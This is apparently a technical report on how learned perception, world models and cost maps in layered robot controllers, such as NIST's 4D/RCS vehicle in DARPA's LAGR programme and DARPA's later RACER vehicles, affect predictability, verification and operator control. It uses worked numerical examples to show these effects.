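# Learned Components in Hierarchical Robot Controllers and Their Effect on Predictability

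## How a layered robot controller works and where learning enters it

A hierarchical controller is a robot controller built in layers. The slow layers at the top set goals and plan routes, the fast layers at the bottom move the motors, and each layer in between turns a goal from above into shorter-term commands for the layer below. Engineers use layers because a moving robot must make some decisions over minutes, such as which side of a wood to drive around, and others within milliseconds, such as how much current to send to the steering motor. A single program that handled both in full detail would be too slow.

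Engineers used to write every layer by hand, but now they often train parts of a layer on data. These learned components include neural networks that label camera images or predict how the robot's body will respond to a command. An engineer can work out what a hand-written rule will do by reading it, but nobody can do that with millions of trained weights, so predicting the robot's behavior requires other evidence. The kind and amount of evidence needed depend on which layer learns, what stays fixed around it, what people can verify, and how a person can direct or stop the robot.

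The layers are easiest to see in an older design from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) presents it as a reference architecture, a template that specifies the parts of a controller and what passes between them but leaves the algorithms inside each part to whoever builds the robot. RCS stands for Real-time Control System. Albus and Barbera, in *RCS*, trace it back to a 1970s laboratory robot and a theory of the cerebellum, the part of the brain responsible for fine movement. The "4D" (three dimensions of space and one of time) comes from a German approach to machine vision.

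NIST developed this version for Demo III, a US Army programme of experimental unmanned ground vehicles, but the vehicles never ran all the layers in those trials. Albus reported in *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* that the three lowest layers of planning and control were more or less complete, and that the vehicles regularly drove more than a kilometre through woods, fields and tall grass without human help. This is decent evidence for the lower layers, but the upper layers were little more than a design at that point.

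### One node

The stack consists of copies of one building block, the node. Each node takes a task from the node above it and issues smaller tasks to the nodes below. Each node contains four processes that share a database.

Sensory processing turns raw signals into objects and events. Albus and colleagues model the sensor signal as y = H(x, u, η), where x is the true state of the world, u the robot's own action and η noise. The controller needs x, but a sensor such as a camera provides only y, so sensory processing has to estimate x from y. It does this by comparing the sensor signal with the one the node predicted.

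World modelling keeps the node's best estimate of the state x, in the form of maps, lists of objects and numbers such as speed and position. It also predicts how the state will change, using a system model ẋ = f(x, u, γ), where f gives the rate of change for the present state x, an action u and some noise γ. The world model can therefore answer queries about the present state ("what is?") and about the effects of possible actions ("what if?").

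Value judgment computes numerical values for the cost, risk and benefit of a plan, the importance of an object, and the reliability of a piece of information. A selector then picks the plan with the best value. This report refers to value judgment and the selector together as the decision function.

Behaviour generation makes plans and carries them out. It contains a planner that looks ahead and, for each subordinate node, one executor that acts in the present.

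Then there is the operator interface, which connects a person to all of these processes, in every node and at every layer.

### The planning loop

Suppose a node has the task of getting the vehicle to a point 50 metres ahead, and a fallen tree lies across the direct line. The architecture prescribes the following loop, which repeats for as long as the planning period stays open:

1. The planner proposes a tentative plan: drive straight on.
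2. The world model predicts the result: a collision after 30 metres.
3. Value judgment scores the predicted result, at minus 100 for instance.
4. The selector compares the score with that of the best plan so far. If the new plan scores higher, it replaces the old one in a buffer. Otherwise the selector discards it.

On the next pass, the planner proposes a swing to the left, the world model predicts a late arrival over rough ground, and value judgment scores the plan at minus 12. The plan goes into the buffer. A swing to the right scores minus 20, so the left-hand plan stays there. When the planning period ends, the buffered plan goes to the executors and planning starts again.

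Once it has a plan, an executor compares the state of the world with the next subgoal. If the two match within a tolerance, it moves on to the next step. If they differ moderately, it corrects its action using the control law u = u_ff + G(x* − x_d), where u_ff is the planned action, x* the predicted state, x_d the desired state, and G a matrix that sets how strongly to correct. If the difference is out of range, the executor drops the plan and runs a prepared emergency action, such as stopping, to allow time for a new plan. The problem passes to the layer above only when correction, emergency action and replanning have all failed.

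Albus explains that a clock or some other event triggers each node, which then reads its inputs, starts any computation it needs, and writes its outputs without waiting for that computation to finish. A slow planner delivers its plan on a later cycle. How busy the computer is can therefore affect how many plans the loop gets through and on which cycle the selected plan arrives, which matters a good deal for predictability.

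### Why each layer plans ten times further and ten times more coarsely

Albus and colleagues give these timings for a military vehicle. The last column is simple arithmetic for a speed of 10 metres per second.

| Layer | What it coordinates | Plans ahead | New plan every | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | Individual actuators | 50 ms | 5 ms | 0.5 m |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators | 500 ms | 50 ms | 5 m |
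| Subsystem | Obstacle avoidance, camera direction | 5 s | 500 ms | 50 m |
| Vehicle | All subsystems of one vehicle | 1 min | 5 s | 600 m |
| Section | Several vehicles | 10 min | 1 min | 6 km |

Further layers for platoon, company and battalion continue up to plans for a whole day.

The factor of ten comes from the rule of thumb, based on effort, that a plan at any layer has about ten steps. Each step becomes the goal for a complete ten-step plan one layer down. Without layers, a controller planning ten minutes ahead in 5-millisecond steps would need 120,000 steps. With only two options per step, there would be 2^120,000 possible plans, compared with 1,024 for a ten-step plan. Layering replaces this impossible search with five small ones. Maps also keep a roughly constant number of cells as the area grows, so each cell covers more ground.

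The architecture's formula for the number of layers is N ≈ log_k(P_H/P_L), where P_H and P_L are the longest and shortest planning horizons and k is the number of steps in a plan. With horizons of ten minutes and 50 milliseconds and k = 10, it gives about 4.1, which corresponds to the number of jumps between the five layers in the table rather than the number of layers. The timings are design choices that depend on the machine, though the factor of ten predates the military vehicles and appears in Albus's *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991).

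The timing also affects how serious an error is. A bad command from the servo layer is replaced after 5 milliseconds, but a bad goal from the section layer can last for a minute, and the layers below will carry it out accurately.

### Where learning can enter a node

4D/RCS allows learning but does not require it. Albus and Barbera note that neural networks, finite state machines or if-then rules could in theory all implement its processes. Albus and colleagues write that task knowledge can come from a programmer, a search or learning, and that experience can modify control laws. The engineer therefore chooses which part of a node to learn from data, and the fallen tree example shows why that choice matters.

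If the learned component is in sensory processing and misclassifies a tree trunk as a shadow, the map will show open ground where the tree stands. The vehicle will then hit the tree even though the predictor, the scoring and the planner all work as designed.

If the learned component is in the world model, the map may show a trunk while the learned function f wrongly predicts that the vehicle will climb over it. Value judgment then returns a correct score for an event that will not happen. If only the scoring is learned, perhaps as a cost map (a grid of the ground in which each cell holds a number for how risky or slow it is to cross), the node may predict the jolt from the trunk perfectly and still give it too low a penalty.

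Errors in a learned component that only proposes plans do less harm, because the controller still predicts and scores the result of each plan before the motors act. If prediction and scoring are sound, a poor proposer mainly leaves the robot with fewer good options. An engineer can instead replace the whole loop with a policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions. The policy may drive better than the loop did, but a bare policy doesn't produce candidate plans, predicted results or scores, so an investigator has far fewer intermediate values to examine after a crash.

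### Built in or bolted on

An engineer can also add a learned component alongside a finished controller without changing it. For example, a small network could add at most two degrees to the command from a hand-written steering controller on slippery ground. The network's output enters at one point, where a fixed limit caps it. If the network performs badly, the engineer can switch it off and return to the original controller, whose test results still apply.

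A learned component built into a node cannot be removed so easily. NIST took this approach with its LAGR ground robot. In *The LAGR Project*, Albus, Bostelman and colleagues aimed to insert learning algorithms into the modules that make up 4D/RCS. If a learned terrain classifier is removed from such a controller, the world model has no terrain to store. The planner, the cost function and the layers above all depend on the classifier's output, so its errors spread to them too.

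The bolted-on arrangement is easier to reason about than built-in learning, but it is less safe than it looks. An extra two degrees of steering, applied fifty times in a row at the wrong moment, can put a vehicle in a situation the original controller never had to handle. The old test results describe only the original controller running alone. They apply again once the network is off, provided the vehicle can still recover, which is why designers of run-time assurance (a monitor that hands over from an unproven controller to a simpler, trusted one) care so much about handing over early. A tight cap on the network's corrections also limits what it can contribute, whereas built-in learning can change the robot's model of the world, which was the reason for wanting it.

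### Frozen or still learning

A team can train a component, test it and ship it unchanged, or let it keep adjusting itself in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, distinguishes learned AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, from learning AI, which adapts in the operating environment. Engineers also use the terms off-line and on-line learning, but the FAA avoids them because "on-line" suggests an internet connection.

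Learned AI and learning AI differ in how far a test result can be relied on later, because a test describes only the weights the system had at the time. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA holds that developers can assure learned AI as part of system design and validation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken its original safety profile.

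The term "frozen" needs some care because three different things can change while a robot runs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes them. New observations can update the robot's estimate of its surroundings, which happens in any controller with sensors. The robot can store records or skills in a memory for later use without changing the network. Training can also change the weights themselves, and according to the survey, the new weights then need validation before release.

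Stored memory can change a robot's behavior even when its weights are frozen. If a map persists between runs, the robot may take a different route because of what happened on an earlier run. NIST's robot worked partly in this way. *Learning in a Hierarchical Control System*, by Albus, Bostelman and colleagues, describes maps that the robot updates as it drives and can reuse on later attempts. In 1991, Albus had defined learning as moving short-term memory into long-term memory and behaving differently as a result. A saved map counts as learning under that definition, so a developer's statement that the weights are fixed does not establish that the robot has stopped learning.

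### Four senses of predictability

People who disagree about whether a robot is predictable often have different properties in mind. There are at least four, and a robot can have some without the others.

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output.
- A proven bound: whatever the robot does, some quantity (speed, distance from a wall, force on a person) stays inside a limit that somebody has proved.
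- A known failure rate: nobody can say which run will go wrong, but there is a trustworthy figure for how many will.
- Operator foresight: a person who watches the robot can tell what it will do next.

For example, a delivery cart might use a frozen network to choose left or right at a fork from its camera image, and a mechanical governor to stay below 1 metre per second. The network always gives the same answer for an identical image, so the choice is repeatable. The speed has a proven bound that does not depend on the network. But a slightly different shadow might change the network's answer, so the person walking behind the cart cannot predict which way it will turn, and the cart therefore lacks operator foresight.

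Its failure rate is also unknown until somebody counts its errors. Suppose the cart takes 300 forks without a wrong turn. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^300, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The owner can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under roughly one in a hundred for forks like those 300. Snow on the path would be a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and those the cart now meets, and the owner could infer little from the 1% figure about the error rate in snow.

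If a coin flip replaced the network, the turns would no longer be repeatable, but the speed bound would still hold and the failure rate would be known to be exactly half of all turns. If the network stayed and switched on an indicator lamp two seconds before each turn, the walker could anticipate the turn, and the other three properties would not change.

Freezing a network, then, mainly helps with repeatability. The FAA (2024) similarly told its research advisory committee, in a slide, that learned AI creates deterministic algorithms. But repeatability is more certain for the frozen component than for the whole robot, which can behave unrepeatably even without learning. For example, the 4D/RCS planning loop stops when time runs out, so a fully hand-written controller can meet the same scene twice, evaluate 40 candidate plans one time and 35 the other, and choose differently.

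How well someone can predict a machine's behavior depends on the person as well as the machine. The FAA stresses that a pilot needs a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions. It also objects to describing AI as if it were human, partly because people would then expect it to fail the way humans do.

### Verifying a component and verifying a loop

Formally verifying something means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. How useful the proof is depends on what it is about.

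A typical claim about a single component N is that for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y. For example, the network steers right whenever the cart is to the left of the centre line. This claim does not cover what happens after the network issues the steering command.

A claim about the closed loop covers the robot's body and surroundings as well as the network. If the state at step k is x_k, the sensors deliver h(x_k), and disturbances are w_k, then the next state is x_{k+1} = F(x_k, N(h(x_k)), w_k), where F describes how the robot and its surroundings respond. The claim is that x_k stays in the safe set at every step, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted disturbance. This is closer to what a bystander cares about, but it is much harder to prove because the network's output affects its own next input. The proof also depends on how accurately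 F describes the real robot and its surroundings.

A control loop can fail even when a proof about one of its components is correct. Suppose x_k is a cart's distance in metres from the centre line at step k, and the component always steers back towards the line by 1.2 times the distance it receives. With fresh readings, x_{k+1} = x_k − 1.2x_k = −0.2x_k, and the cart settles almost at once. If the readings arrive one step late, x_{k+1} = x_k − 1.2x_{k−1}. A cart that has been standing 1 metre off the line is then 1.4 metres off on the other side after two steps, 1.9 metres off after five, and about 2.6 metres off after eight. The component makes the right correction for each reading, but the readings are out of date. Albus and colleagues state the general rule that strong feedback is stable only where delays are short compared with the response of the system.

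Delay is one of several reasons a controller can perform badly even when each of its components works well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable, or the movement late, and telling these apart requires evidence from each component. That evidence helps locate the source of a failure even when it proves nothing about the loop as a whole.

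Learned components pose a further obstacle because, as the FAA points out, conventional assurance in aviation assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, and this assumption does not readily extend to a system that learned its task. An engineer can still prove things about a trained network by treating it as a very large formula, but there is no written intention to check the formula against. Somebody has to state the property first, and "recognises a fallen tree" is not easy to state.

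### What the operator can reach

Human authority here means the practical ability of a person to set the robot's goals, override its choices and stop it. 4D/RCS was generous on this point, at least on paper. Through the interface in each node, Albus and colleagues wanted an operator to be able to do the following:

- set goals: insert commands, change the mission, select or verify targets, authorise the use of weapons;
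- change the weighing of options: alter priorities, adjust parameters, change speed;
- take over: override or modify behaviour, or drive by remote control;
- halt, pause, or advance one step at a time;
- look inside: read the maps and estimates, and display a planned path before or while the vehicle follows it.

Displaying the path lets the operator see the robot's planned movements in advance, which is possible only because the node has an explicit plan. Similarly, each node accepts only a fixed set of tasks over the command channel. If a task is outside that set or its conditions fail, the node returns an error message with the reason.

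Some limits on human control have nothing to do with learning. No person can intervene in a loop that runs every 5 milliseconds, so people control the lower layers only by setting their limits in advance and having a stop that works. Losing radio contact also limits control. The designers expected vehicles to be out of contact for long stretches, so they gave each one a surrogate chain of command, a copy of its superiors' nodes that estimates what they would order if they could reach the vehicle.

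The architecture relies most heavily on its decision functions to keep the robot obedient. Albus and colleagues claim that the cost functions assure obedience to direct orders and, when the robot is out of contact with its commander, respect for the commander's goals, priorities and rules of engagement. If engineers write the cost functions by hand, they can at least look for the term that penalises a forbidden act and check its size. If the costs are learned from data, there may be no such term, and a "risk" slider on the operator's screen will change whatever training happened to connect it to. The halt command avoids this problem as long as its path to the brakes bypasses the learned part.

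## NIST's ground robot with learning in its perception, maps and route choice

In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a programme called Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR). Off-road robots of the time mapped their surroundings with lasers or stereo cameras and used hand-written rules to determine which parts of the map they could cross. According to *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007), these robots tended to repeat the same errors, and their speed over complex ground had only doubled in a decade. DARPA expected machine learning to speed up progress.

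NIST joined the programme with a 4D/RCS controller and added learning to the controller's sensory processing, world model and behaviour generation. The controller kept learning while the robot drove, so it is what the FAA calls learning AI.

The robot weighed about 100 kg and had two driven wheels in front and casters behind. It carried two pairs of colour stereo cameras, a GPS receiver, inertial sensors, wheel encoders and a bumper with a switch. Albus and colleagues built only two layers because the test courses were about 100 metres on a side and a run usually took less than four minutes. Each layer had a map of 200 by 200 cells. The lower layer's map had cells 0.2 metres wide and covered a 40-metre square around the robot, while the upper layer's had cells 0.6 metres wide and covered a 120-metre square.

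NIST's robot had no separate module for value judgment, which is part of the standard node. The world model and the planner shared that work, so the numbers in the map both described the ground and formed part of the decision function. Any learner that changed the map therefore also changed how the robot scored its routes.

### Learning the colour of safe ground

Stereo cameras measure distance by comparing two images, which works only at fairly short range. A robot that depends on them can drive deep into a dead end that a person would have noticed from the start. NIST's controller learned from nearby ground what crossable terrain looks like, then used this to judge distant parts of the image. This works only if ground that looks alike is about equally easy to cross.

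One of the learners uses colour alone and needs no distance measurements. It assumes that the strip directly in front of the robot, 1 metre wide and 2 metres long, is safe ground. It counts the colours in that strip in a histogram, here a table of 30 by 30 bins for combinations of red and green. Another histogram holds the colours of the background, which the program first samples above the horizon and up to 50 pixels below it. For a pixel of a given colour, let N_ground and N_background be the counts in the matching bins. The probability that the pixel shows ground is then

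P_ground = N_ground / (N_ground + N_background)

and the pixel's cost is

Cost = 250 × (1 − P)

where P is the value of P_ground smoothed over several frames. The scale runs from 0 for the easiest ground to 250 for the worst. If a colour has turned up 90 times in the ground histogram and 10 times in the background, P_ground is 0.9 and the cost settles at 25.

The smoothing formula is P = (w·P_{t−1} + c·P_t) / (w + c), where P_{t−1} comes from the previous frames, P_t from the new one, and w and c are weights. The program increases w up to a maximum as frames accumulate. With w at 9 and c at 1, a new frame moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new value. Smoothing removes flicker, but it also makes a pixel's cost depend on earlier frames, so the same image can produce different costs.

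Grass, dirt and mulch have different colours, so the program keeps several colour histograms of the ground and uses whichever gives the highest probability. To add a new one, it collects data for a while and then picks the histogram least like those it already has. Hand-written rules stop this process when the map shows an obstacle in the strip, when the robot stands still, or when it turns faster than 10 degrees per second. Without the obstacle rule, a robot facing a hedge could add hedge colours to its models of safe ground.

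### Terrain models with a hand-written teacher

A more elaborate learner gets its examples from a stereo rule that NIST wrote by hand. The rule scans up each image column from a point known to be ground and labels a pixel an obstacle if it rises high enough and abruptly enough. It lets the robot ignore anything shorter than 5 centimetres.

The labelled points then fall into map cells 0.2 metres wide. For each cell, the program records the colour ratios, brightness, texture and contrast of the points, and counts how many the stereo rule labelled ground or obstacle. Once a cell has enough points, and at least 95% of them share a label, the program can merge it into an existing terrain model if it closely resembles one, or otherwise make it a new model. The model's cost is the share of obstacle points, N_obstacle / (N_ground + N_obstacle), so a new model's cost starts either at 0.05 or below,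 or at 0.95 or above.

To use the models, the program slides a small window, typically 16 by 16 pixels, over the image, finds the model that best matches each position, and assigns that model's cost to the window. If no model matches well enough, the window stays unclassified. The program can thus use measurements from a few metres of ground to assign costs to large parts of an image, out to the horizon.

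The learner also extends the stereo rule's mistakes to similar-looking terrain. Tall grass rises abruptly, so the stereo rule may label it an obstacle even though the robot could push through it. The learner then rates everything that looks like tall grass as hard to traverse. NIST added learning from experience to correct such errors. When the robot drives across a cell, the program rates that cell and its model as more traversable, and when the bumper hits something, it rates them as less so. The bumper can't correct every error, because it won't detect a ditch that the cameras have missed before the wheels drop into it.

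Both visual learners can also assign a correct label to the wrong map cell. Without stereo, the program calculates a pixel's position by assuming that the ground is flat. Albus and colleagues consider this assumption usually valid very close to the vehicle, but it can fail on a slope further away.

### One number for each cell

The world model receives costs from several sources and fuses them for each map cell with a weighted sum:

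Cost_cell = W_s × Cost_stereo + W_l × Cost_learned + W_c × Cost_colour

Here Cost_stereo comes from the hand-written obstacle rule, Cost_learned from the terrain models and Cost_colour from the colour histograms. The constants W_s, W_l and W_c set how much each source counts. If the bumper has hit something in the cell, Albus and colleagues replace the whole sum with a bumper cost, so low learned costs cannot offset a collision.

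The program stores each source's cost and a confidence value separately, and combines them when the planner needs an overall figure. The stereo and colour sources send data five times a second, the terrain learner three times, and the bumper ten to twenty times.

In 2006 the weights were still constants, but Albus and colleagues were experimenting with learning them. They planned to adjust the weights according to how well the sources agreed, which would have brought learning directly into the decision function. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy here, because the colour histograms and the terrain models can both rely on the flat-ground assumption and so agree on a wrong position.

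### Maps and routes kept for the next run

The controller can save the upper layer's map at the end of a run and load it at the next start. NIST saved only this coarser map because a saved map has to line up with the new one, and the lower layer's maps are harder to align. The lower layer tracks position from wheel turns and inertial sensors, so its estimate drifts as the robot travels. The upper layer uses GPS, which is noisy but doesn't drift in the same way, and an error of a few centimetres matters less when cells are 0.6 metres wide. Albus and colleagues still call this alignment, known as map registration, an unsolved problem. A badly aligned map puts obstacles in the wrong places and could make navigation impossible.

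The controller also saves any route that reached the goal, after removing the loops and side trips that came from exploring dead ends. The next run can use the shortened route as a guide.

Apart from these saved routes, NIST wrote almost all of the behaviour generation by hand. A standard search algorithm, A*, plans over the upper map by finding the route through its grid with the lowest total penalty. Before each search, the program slightly lowers the penalty for cells just ahead of the robot and raises it for cells behind, so that the robot doesn't keep switching between two nearly equal routes. A waypoint follower then picks a short path from a preset list, scoring each one for progress, distance from obstacles and speed. Below that, an interface module limits acceleration and converts the chosen heading into wheel speeds, which a controller supplied with the robot carries out.

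The waypoint follower also has a hand-written state table of special behaviours:

- In aggressive mode the robot ignores the map, except for obstacles the bumper has found, and heads straight for the goal. NIST used short bursts of this to get out of tall grass.
- On a hill the robot tries to keep going, because a pause costs momentum and makes the wheels slip.
- In a narrow gap it slows down, builds a more detailed map and considers more paths.
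- When the wheels slip it reverses, then tries a random series of speeds and directions until something works.
- After a bumper hit it backs away at once.

Some of this controller's least predictable behaviour came from its slip routine, which involves no learning. The routine draws its moves at random, so an engineer who has read all of its code still cannot predict which way the robot will lurch.

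### How one bump changes the next run

The following example uses invented numbers to trace a single bump through the controller. It assumes that the terrain models feed the learned term in the cost formula, as NIST designed them to. (Both 2006 papers also mention that the upper sensory module did not yet send its models to the world model, so the software was probably still catching up with the design.)

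Suppose the goal is 12 metres ahead, which is 20 cells on the upper map. The straight route crosses five cells of grass, ten of dead leaves and five more of grass. A detour around the leaves crosses 32 cells of grass. A stump is hidden under the near edge of the leaves.

The leaf model contains 96 ground points and 4 obstacle points, so its obstacle share is 0.04, which gives a cost of 10 on the 250-point scale. For a leaf cell, stereo gives a cost of 10 and the colour histograms give 20. With weights of 0.5 for stereo, 0.3 for the terrain models and 0.2 for colour, the fused cost is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. A grass cell has a cost of 15. The total cost is 270 for the straight route and 480 for the way round, so A* chooses the straight route.

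The robot reaches the leaves and hits the stump. The bumper rule sets the stump's cell to 250, and the program also corrects the leaf model. Albus and colleagues do not say how large this correction is, so suppose it adds 100 obstacle points. The model's obstacle share rises to 104/200, or 0.52, and its cost rises to 130. An ordinary leaf cell now has a cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 130 + 0.2 × 20 = 48, although the robot has not touched it.

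From the edge of the leaves, a path just to the side of the stump would now cost 10 × 48 + 5 × 15 = 555. Backing off and going round over 30 cells of grass would cost 30 × 15 = 450, so the robot goes round and reaches the goal late.

For the second run it starts in the same place with the same program, but loads the saved map.

| Value an engineer can read | First run, at the start | Second run, at the start |
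|---|---|---|
| Obstacle share in the leaf model | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Cost from the leaf model | 10 | 130 |
| Fused cost of an ordinary leaf cell | 12 | 48 |
| Cost of the cell with the stump | 12 | 250 |
| Straight route | 270 | 630 |
| Way round | 480 | 480 |

A* routes the robot around the leaves from the start, and the saved route goes the same way. Someone who had watched only the beginning of the first run would wrongly expect the robot to drive straight on.

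The robot did not try the leaves again because its terrain model generalised from one stump to everything that looked like leaves. If the bump had changed only the cell with the stump, the route beside it would have had a path cost of about 195 from the edge of the leaves, and the robot would have tried them again.

The leaves were harmless, so the generalisation was wrong. The robot is unlikely to discover this, because it can only lower the traversal cost it assigns to leaves by driving over them, and the high cost now keeps it away. It may therefore never correct an overly pessimistic model, as it would an overly optimistic one after a collision. This bias towards caution suits a robot that should avoid damage, but it could also leave the robot unable to find a route through passable ground.

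The example also shows how a gradual change in a learned value can cause a sudden change in behaviour. The two routes have equal costs when a leaf cell is at 33, which corresponds to a leaf-model cost of 80. The robot drives straight on at 79 and goes round at 81. An operator watching the leaf-model cost rise gradually over several runs would see no change in the robot's route until the cost passed 80.

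### What engineers and operators can reach

This controller was in one respect much easier to inspect than a modern neural network. Each terrain model consists of a few dozen numbers, which make up five eight-bin histograms, a contrast value and the obstacle share. An engineer who wants to know why the robot avoided the leaves can trace the rise in cost from the route back to the map cell, then to the leaf model, and then to the bump.

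NIST built tools for inspecting the data inside the robot's control system. The operator's display shows the camera images, both maps and the planned route, and it can show the map that each sensor module would have produced alone. A diagnostic program gives engineers access to the message buffers between processes and lets them plot variables over time. The display always reads the latest message in a buffer, so the person watching can miss a value that lasts only a moment. Stored logs, which the system could replay one step at a time, help catch such values.

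An engineer can use the numbers to trace how the controller reached a decision, but needs the robot's saved memory as well as its program to work out what it will do next. Two robots with the same program can learn different models from the same course if they drive it in opposite directions, because the order in which they meet the terrain affects which models they create. Reproducing a run therefore requires saving the histograms, terrain models, map and route along with the software version.

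People can control the robot fairly simply through the same memory. The top module, the supervisor, signals the other modules when to save and clear their maps, so NIST's engineers could start a run with a blank map. They could also change the controller's behaviour directly by writing new values into the buffers during a run. The operator set the final goal in a file of coordinates, and the robot carried an emergency-stop radio.

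A* is the easiest part of this system to prove something about. With a suitable heuristic, it finds the optimal route through any grid, judged by the grid's own values. This holds even if the learned components put wrong values in the grid, so it doesn't show that the route is safe.

### DARPA's tests

Earlier robotics programmes had let each team build its own vehicle, which made comparison very difficult. For LAGR, DARPA supplied eight teams with two robots each, identical within manufacturing tolerances. The teams sent their software to a separate government team, which loaded it onto the same kind of robot and ran it about once a month. The government team changed the courses each time so that teams could not tailor their software to one of them. About 70% of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, with others in New Hampshire and Texas.

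The robots came with working navigation software from Carnegie Mellon University, which served as the baseline. Jackel and colleagues explain that the test team divided each program's average speed by the baseline's speed on the same course. If the baseline averaged 0.5 metres per second on a wooded course and a team's program averaged 0.75, the team's score would be 1.5. This partly corrected for differences in difficulty between courses.

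To reach the programme's second phase, a team had to beat the baseline by 10% on two of the last three tests of the first phase. DARPA deliberately set this threshold low to encourage risky ideas that might need more time. All eight teams passed, with speeds between 1.2 and 2.2 times the baseline. The target for the second phase was three times the baseline.

These results are good evidence that the teams improved off-road navigation, since an independent group ran the tests on common hardware. They are weaker evidence that learning caused the improvement, because the teams could replace any part of the baseline, including its planner and obstacle detector. A faster run might be due as much to better hand-written code as to learning. NIST also gave its colour classifier ready-made models of mulch paths, white lime paths and orange plastic fences, all of which appeared often in the tests.

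NIST was one of the eight teams, although NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)* describes its role as a standard participant outside the competition. Its score was therefore somewhere between 1.2 and 2.2, but Jackel and colleagues don't break the range down by team. The submitted manuscript of NIST's 2006 journal paper illustrates the learners with maps and classified images from the government's log files but contains no speeds or completion times. The abstract of *Integrating Learning Into a Hierarchical Vehicle Control System* (Albus, Bostelman and colleagues, 2007) mentions results from the independent tests and an evaluation of one learner but gives no figures for either.

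NIST tested the terrain learner separately. *Performance Evaluation of a Terrain Traversability Learning Algorithm* (Shneier, Shackleford and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. A program picked random points in camera images, a person labelled each one for traversability, and the researchers compared those labels with the learner's. This produces a useful error rate for one component, but it treats every point equally, even though a mistake about a distant treetop matters less than one about a rock in front of the wheels. It also relies on a person's judgment from an image, and a person can overlook a stump under leaves just as the learner can.

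In the second phase, NIST stopped entering its own system in the competition and built a "best-of" controller from the strongest modules of all the teams. It wrote a common interface so that a team could plug in a different perception or control algorithm fairly easily. It also standardised the colours on the operator displays, so that a given colour meant the same cost whichever team's software was running. But a common interface guarantees only that one module can read another's output. If a new terrain learner gives systematically higher costs than the old one, the planner will choose different routes even though its own code hasn't changed.

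### What average speed leaves out

DARPA scored speed, and a robot can become faster without becoming more predictable. Suppose a robot finishes a course in 100 seconds every time with one program, but with another takes 60 seconds on half its runs and 140 on the rest. The average times are equal, but only the first program lets an operator know in advance when the robot will arrive.

The test team ran each program several times on a course, expecting, according to Albus and colleagues, that learning would improve the later runs. A change between runs therefore counted in a program's favour if it saved time. The repeated runs could have shown how much a program's behaviour varied, but the published speed ratios don't separate useful changes from unexplained ones. A fairer test of repeatability would restore the same saved memory before every run and measure how much the routes still differed.

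The speed ratios also do not show how often the robot failed. Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues (2009), in *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, describe another LAGR robot as very robust and write that it would typically reach a goal several hundred metres away. Someone relying on the robot would need to know whether "typically" means three runs in four or 99 in a hundred. The speed score did not measure whether an operator could foresee the robot's route, or whether the robot would stay within some limit on every possible course.

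### RACER and retraining in a day

DARPA returned to learned off-road driving in 2021 with RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), and announced the programme's close in January 2026. The vehicles were far larger than the LAGR robot. According to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, the first phase used Polaris all-terrain vehicles, and the second added Textron M5 vehicles of about 9 tons. At that weight, an error in the cost map matters more, and it is no longer acceptable for the vehicle to detect obstacles such as stumps by hitting them.

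DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the product as a "stack" of algorithms, datasets and neural network models that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. The stack needs neither GPS nor a premade map. DARPA considers its most important achievement to be the perception system, which predicts ground that the sensors cannot yet detect, such as the continuation of a track beyond the crest of a hill, and makes the vehicle more cautious when the evidence is ambiguous. NIST's robot also extended its map beyond the range of its stereo cameras, but it could only rate how traversable ground was if that ground was visible in the image.

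RACER's programme manager, Stuart Young, claims that adapting the system to a new environment now takes a day, whereas retraining a model used to take weeks. In its account, DARPA does not say how much new data this takes, who labels it, or which tests a retrained model must pass before soldiers use it. Retraining between missions has an advantage over NIST's method of learning on the move because a team can freeze the new weights and test them before the vehicle sets off. But a unit that retrains in a day and leaves at once loses much of that advantage.

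Soldiers used the vehicles in two trials in the autumn of 2025. In October, the US Army's 36th Engineer Brigade paired the heavy vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise at the National Training Center in California. Young compared this to human scouts going 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. A sergeant in the regiment said the system was "working very well for what we need it to".

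The trials show that soldiers could give the vehicles realistic tasks, which is a stronger result than a drive by the developers on their own test track. They don't establish how often the vehicles needed help. DARPA states that RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the autumn tests, but gives no total distance or number of interventions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* repeats the agency's account and adds no figures. Such a count is not hard to make, since the PerceptOR trials, which DARPA ran before LAGR, recorded how often operators had to step in.

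To claim with 95% confidence that a vehicle needs human intervention less than once per 100 kilometres, a team would have to drive about 300 kilometres on comparable ground without an intervention. At an assumed average of 20 kilometres per hour, that would take one vehicle 15 hours, on top of the day spent on retraining. Even at a rate of exactly one intervention per 100 kilometres, a 15-kilometre scouting trip would have about a 14% chance of needing at least one.

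## Walking robots with learned balance and gait

NIST's ground robot learned about terrain, but the controller that came with the vehicle still drove its wheels. In many walking robots, engineers now train the fast bottom layer, which places the feet and keeps the body upright. If the controller freezes, a walking robot in mid-stride will fall over, while a slow wheeled robot will usually roll to a stop.

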